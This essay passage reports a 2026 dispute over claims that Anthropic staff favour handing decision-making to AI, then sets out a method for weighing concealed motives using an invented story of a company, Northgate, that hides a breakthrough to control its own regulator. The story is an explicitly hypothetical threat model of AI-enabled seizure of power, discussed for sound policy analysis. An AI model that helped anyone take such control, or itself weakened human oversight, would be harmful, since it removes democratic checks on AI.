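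The two sides cannot both be right about this. In one of the studies, Israelis who showed more of the bias were more likely to see the conflict as unresolvable. In another, the bias shrank when researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. So at least some of the bias seems to come from a lack of effort, and people can correct it when they have a reason to.

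Waytz and colleagues studied political and ethnic conflicts, not companies, and accusations against AI companies are usually about greed. But the same pattern is easy to recognise in the dispute over AI. In 2025 Sacks described the network of people worried about AI, in which he included Anthropic, as "committed leftists" and "Trump haters". Many members of that network would say they are trying to protect humanity. The studies' results are a reason to distrust both descriptions, particularly when they come from someone inside the dispute.

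### What Anthropic's staff are said to want

On 25 November 2026, the dispute moved from the companies' public warnings to their employees' private opinions. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) wrote that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Mills also cited Amodei's remark in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and an old company slide mentioning a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

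Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views about letting AI do those tasks. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

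Both could be right, because "some decision-making power" is a broad phrase. An employee who wants AI to choose cancer treatments and one who wants it to replace Congress would both fit Axios's description. The reporting also mixes predictions with wishes. In a longer follow-up, reposted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios's sources say it is common to believe that AI *will* take over decisions, a belief someone could hold while dreading the outcome.

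The slide is weaker evidence than it first appears. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote it as a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The phrase about a god in a box was in brackets, and "(=infinity!?)" followed the last number. It reads like a prompt for discussion, perhaps with a joke in it. Kaplan is still an executive there, though, and could say what he meant.

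Amodei's reply also has gaps. He argued that if he favoured government by AI he would say so publicly, as he had with other unpopular views. But his company had joined the stock market a week earlier, so he would have had good reason to keep that view quiet. His essays are better evidence for him, because in them he called for democratic control of AI before anyone accused him of opposing it. He also defended one of his earlier remarks, about autonomous weapons, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* objects that he did not address them. He did not explain which "life-critical" decisions he had meant in February.

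Even if Axios described its sources' opinions perfectly, those opinions would be an aggregate attitude in List's sense, not Anthropic's own intent. "Some" of about 5,300 employees could also mean fifty or three thousand. The company's intent appears in its decisions, such as how it trains its AI, Claude, and what it lets Claude do unsupervised. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. But it also told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Those statements show how much of its own work Anthropic has already given to Claude, but they do not suggest a plan to hand over government.

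The employees' opinions may be more useful for forecasting. If these employees will one day decide what to delegate, their opinions are some guide to what Anthropic will do in five years, even if the company has decided nothing yet.

Rival companies also attributed each other's statements to self-interest. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Critics make much the same charge against his own warnings. Castro observes that Altman's stated position on human control resembles Amodei's.

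Obsolete argues that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build a technology meant to replace human labour. Its main objection to Amodei is that he and his competitors have gone ahead without asking. Because they have done so openly, the objection does not depend on any secret.

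## How should a scenario that needs a concealed motive be written and judged?

A scenario writer can include a concealed motive without asking readers to take it on trust if the writer shows how much of the story depends on it and how likely it is. This takes five steps: deleting the motive, replacing it with something more ordinary, presenting whatever still needs the motive as conditional on it, with a probability, naming in advance the evidence for and against it, and rerunning the story with other motives. These steps can be tested on an invented story about an American AI company, Northgate.

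In March 2028 Northgate's researchers build a model that can do nearly all of their own work. The company's leaders want political power, so they tell nobody outside for six months. Congress is writing a law to create a national AI agency, and Northgate's lobbyists get a clause added that lets the agency hire one company to test everyone's models. In September, a week after the law passes, Northgate announces its breakthrough. Only Northgate's model is good enough to do the testing, and by 2030 the company's leaders decide which rivals may release a model and who runs the agency.

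The writer concludes that Congress could make AI law without knowing what AI can do, and that one company could end up controlling its own regulator.

### Delete the motive, then replace it

The first conclusion still follows without the words about political power, because Congress is equally ignorant whatever the reason for the silence. A writer who cares mainly about that conclusion should leave the motive out, since including it accuses someone without strengthening the argument. The second conclusion is weaker without those words, because the story no longer explains why Northgate would want to choose the agency's officials.

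The next step is to look for a more ordinary explanation. Northgate might have an incentive to stay silent, since rivals would work harder on the same idea if they knew it had succeeded. The researchers might have mistaken their results for an error and spent months checking them. Or the silence might be ordinary secrecy, if Northgate never announces a model before its lawyers and security staff have finished with it. In all three cases, the lobbyists could ask for the clause because it would earn their employer money, and they may not even have heard of the breakthrough. A company that tests its competitors' products also has a commercial reason to fail them. Only the last event, in which Northgate's leaders pick the officials, still requires a wish for power, because a company that only wanted profit would gain little from picking them and would risk a scandal.

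In October 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed a similar exercise for policies, called "scenario scrutiny". It recommends that anyone proposing a policy try to write a plausible story in which the policy helps, and keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium". The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Asking about equilibrium reveals a gap in the Northgate story. Rivals would fight a clause that might let a competitor judge their models, so the writer has to explain why they lose. A writer who has invented a villain can easily overlook this, because the villain's plan seems to explain everything.

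A commenter on the proposal objected that leaders such as President Trump often act from ego or whim, and gave tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this, accepting that actors may fail to act in their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but it says the writer should then give the reason.

The group has found such holes in its own work. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI surpasses the best human programmers, but then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme to develop the technology. The Northgate story might similarly need an added explanation of how hundreds of employees kept quiet for six months.

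### State what remains as a condition

The AI Futures Project suggests asking about a plan, "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?" Asking this doesn't accuse anyone, and neither does writing a threat model of an AI-enabled coup. The end of the Northgate story can also be written as a hypothetical: "If the leaders wanted political power enough to hide a breakthrough for it, they could use the clause to choose their own regulators."

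The condition also needs a probability. Say the writer thinks there is a 10% chance that the leaders want power this much. If they do, there is a 30% chance that Northgate ends up controlling its regulator, and if they don't, there is a 2% chance that it happens anyway through ordinary lobbying. The total is:

(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.048, or about 5%

A critic who thinks the writer is far too cynical can replace the 10% with 1%. The total then falls to about 2.3%, so a tenfold disagreement about the motive changes the estimate of the danger only by a factor of two.

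Such probabilities are awkward to put in a story. The AI Futures Project admits that nobody wants to read that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AGI, and recommends putting such figures in footnotes and expandable boxes. Since vivid detail makes events seem more likely, the writer should settle on the 10% estimate before writing the scene in which the leaders plot.

American intelligence analysts have official rules for stating such judgments. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, assigns probability ranges to terms. "Likely" means 55–80%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "almost no chance" 1–5%. On this scale, it is very unlikely that Northgate's leaders want power so much that they would hide a breakthrough to get it.

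Confidence is separate from likelihood because it describes how good the basis for an estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have almost no confidence in a 50% estimate that a stranger is honest. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior officials had found the combination confusing, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University. The Northgate writer could comply by writing: "It is very unlikely that the leaders would hide a breakthrough to gain power. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on how other executives have behaved, not on evidence about these leaders."

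The rules on assumptions matter even more for concealed motives. Analysts must separate what their sources reported from what they assumed. If an assumption is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important information gap, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their judgment. Under these rules, the analysts who presumed in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons would have had to say so and explain how their conclusions would change without that presumption.

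In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's probability scale. The analyst thinks its seven categories are too many and proposes four.

### Name the evidence in advance

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described a method he had designed for comparing explanations. He thought analysts usually pick the answer they find most likely and then look for evidence that supports it. They find plenty, and don't notice that most of it fits other answers equally well.

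In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells analysts to begin by listing every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with help from colleagues who think differently. They then list the evidence, including anything that should have happened but didn't. They put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and judge row by row how well each item fits each hypothesis. They remove any item that fits every hypothesis equally well. Heuer compares such an item to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not with which illness.

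Next they work down the columns, looking for evidence against each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Finally they check which few pieces of evidence the result depends on, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would change their minds.

Northgate's leaders could have several motives at once, so the hypotheses in this table are about the decisive reason for the silence. Each figure estimates how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, which Heuer suggests as a question for analysts who want to use numbers. The writer should publish the figures before any of the events could happen, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

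| Possible evidence | Wish for power | Fear of rivals | Researchers misread the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate says it needed time for safety tests | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It lobbies on the AI law during the silence | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Its records show that researchers confirmed the result in April | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| It tells government testers about the model in confidence in May | 10% | 40% | 10% |
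| It announces the model within a week of the law's passing | 50% | 10% | 10% |

If all five things happen, we remove Northgate's excuse from the table because it fits every hypothesis equally. If each 10% counts as an inconsistency, the third hypothesis has three, while power and rivals have one each and so tie under Heuer's count.

Probabilities can break the tie. The writer began with a 10% chance that power was decisive, 60% for fear of rivals and 30% for a misreading. Multiplying each figure by the numbers in its column and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 20% for power, 79% for rivals and 1% for a misreading. Rivals remains more likely than power because the writer initially thought it six times as likely, and the evidence favours power by only about 1.5 to 1.

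The estimate depends mostly on two rows. If the story about the May briefing were false and Northgate had told no officials, the chance that power was decisive would be about 58%. If the briefing was real but the announcement date came from a product schedule fixed a year earlier, the last row would provide no evidence and the chance would be about 5%. An investigator with one week should check those two facts rather than collect more of Northgate's public statements.

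Heuer also distinguishes unproved hypotheses from disproved ones. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Before writing that there is no evidence of something, analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. Heuer therefore advises them to keep deception on the list of hypotheses until they have disproved it, or at least searched systematically and found nothing. The advice is sound if they also lower the probability of deception after each search that finds nothing. Otherwise the method would protect a claim that no evidence could refute.

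### Whether the method improves judgement

Intelligence agencies taught Heuer's method for years with little evidence that it worked. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* describes a general habit of adopting such techniques because they seem good. Most experiments since then have had disappointing results.

In one trial, researchers trained 25 of 50 intelligence analysts in the method and asked all 50 to judge four hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and perhaps slightly less. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that the trained group also made less use of base rates, which correspond to the writer's 10%, 60% and 30%. But 80% of the untrained analysts also drew a table, so the trial did not cleanly compare using a table with not using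 one.

Karvetski and Mandel suspected that such tasks were too artificial because they supplied exact statistics. In their own experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vaguer, such as a background check that made one answer "likely" or a tip from an informant of doubtful reliability. People who used Heuer's method judged no more consistently than those who used no method, and they treated some evidence that favoured neither answer as if it favoured one. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier study in which users of the method counted two perfectly correlated clues as independent. The equivalent in the Northgate table would be adding a row for each newspaper that reported the May briefing.

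The layout of the table may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university students and staff the same information in three forms. The share who chose the answer that people reach by looking only at supporting evidence was 62% with Heuer's table, 67% with plain text, and 39% with the table turned on its side so that each hypothesis had its own row. They suggest that people find it easier to read across the evidence for one hypothesis at a time.

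The bias that Heuer wanted to correct may also be less common among professionals than he thought. In a second study by Dhami and colleagues, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets used the standard table without training in the method. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% weighed both supporting and opposing evidence. The same paper describes an experiment with 191 law students. Those who had only read about bias were as keen to look for evidence that could clear a suspect as those who had learned the method.

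These results are a good reason not to trust the count of inconsistencies, which ignores supporting evidence and prior probabilities. Because the experimenters usually supplied the hypotheses, the results reveal less about the part of the method that matters most for concealed motives, which is thinking of other explanations. No method can help someone weigh a possibility they have never considered, such as that Northgate's researchers might have misread their own results. The table is also useful in an argument, even if it makes nobody more accurate, because a critic can point to the exact figure that is wrong.

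### Rerun the story with other motives

The last step is to compare what the writer would recommend under each motive. Here are four possible policies for Northgate's world.

| Policy | Wish for power | Fear of rivals | Researchers misread the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report breakthroughs to the government in confidence | Helps if employees can safely report violations | Helps most, because rivals learn nothing | Little use, because the company doesn't know it has one |
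| Outside testers examine companies' internal models every three months | Helps | Helps | Helps most |
| No company may test its rivals' models for the government | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The government removes Northgate's leaders | Helps if their replacements are better | Punishes ordinary business secrecy | Punishes an honest mistake |

A legislator could vote for the second and third policies without any view about Northgate's leaders. Only the proposal to remove the leaders depends on the concealed motive, so the writer should not recommend removing them when the probability of that motive is 10%, or even the 20% that the evidence later supported.

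Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, recommends this approach because experts and forecasters have both been poor at predicting AI. It advises planners to test a strategy against several plausible futures. If the strategy works in only some of them, planners have found the question that most needs a forecast. But the number of futures grows quickly with the number of uncertain factors. One study it describes had 14 factors, which could combine in more than 15 million ways.

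The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank whose expert panel came up earlier, limited the number of scenarios by cutting 25 factors to nine. It treated each factor as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, and lists their assumptions so that policymakers can check a plan against all of them.

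None of the nine factors is a private aim. An escalating rivalry between the United States and China, for example, requires both governments to have launched big projects, such as investing more than $10 billion or nationalising companies. Anyone can check whether they have, but the definition also says that the projects are meant to outpace the other side, which is a motive. CFG originally assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. After its experts suggested that governments might act with more restraint, it wrote two endings, a war and a long, tense standoff.

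The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose not to give its scenarios probabilities, because it wanted readers to take each one seriously. This avoids false precision, but a policymaker then cannot weigh a plan that does well in six endings and badly in four. Counting endings would be a mistake, because CFG did not choose them only for their likelihood. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse mattered more for policy.

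Writers who recommend a policy that addresses only one motive can use a test from the AI Futures Project and check how far they had to twist their most likely story into "a pretzel" before the policy made a difference.

### When a small chance justifies precaution

The hardest case is a harm so large that even a small chance of hostile intent seems to justify a response. In a worse ending, Northgate's leaders use their model to take permanent control of the country. Officials think there is a 1% chance that the leaders want this and would succeed if nobody took precautions. They value the harm at $2 trillion, so the expected harm is $20 billion. Money is a poor measure of losing a democracy, but it allows a comparison.

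| Response | Cost | Share of the harm it prevents | Expected benefit at 1% | Worth its cost if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular outside testing of all companies | $1 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Seizing Northgate | $60 billion | 90% | $18 billion | 3.3% |

If the chance is 1%, testing is well worth its cost, but seizing the company is not. Testing would still be worthwhile at 0.2%. Seizure is even harder to justify once testing is in place, because it then prevents only another 40% of the harm. It would be worth $60 billion only if the chance were above 7.5%.

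A larger estimate of the harm does not by itself justify seizure, because the same estimate applies if someone misuses the model after seizure. An advocate of seizure could put the harm at $200 trillion, which on its own would lower the 3.3% threshold to about 0.03%. With a large enough harm, this reasoning seems to justify any response to any suspicion. But somebody has to control Northgate's model after the government seizes it. If there is also a 1% chance that the president or the new managers would use it to take power, the government has spent $60 billion only to change who poses the risk. Making the harm a hundred times larger raises the expected loss equally in both cases. Testing avoids most of this problem because it gives nobody sole control of a model.

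Precaution under unknown intent therefore works best when the measure takes few resources, applies to everyone and does little damage if the suspicion is wrong. Both intelligence guides allow for such precautions. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises decision-makers to have fallback plans in case a less likely hypothesis proves true, and ODNI considers alternatives particularly important when an unlikely event could have a large impact. Neither tells analysts to judge an event more likely because its consequences would be terrible.

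Officials who pay for testing are hedging against a plot that still has only a 1% chance of existing, just as people buy fire insurance without concluding that their house will burn down. If officials forget this and talk as though the plot were probably real, they will soon use a figure such as 50%, far above the 7.5% threshold, and seize the company without having learned anything new about it. If, say, only one in five people with a plan to take over the country could carry it out, a minister who announced that Northgate's leaders had such a plan would have at least a 95% chance of being wrong.

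Officials should lower the 1% estimate if Northgate lets the testers see everything for two years, and raise it somewhat if the company hides a model from them.
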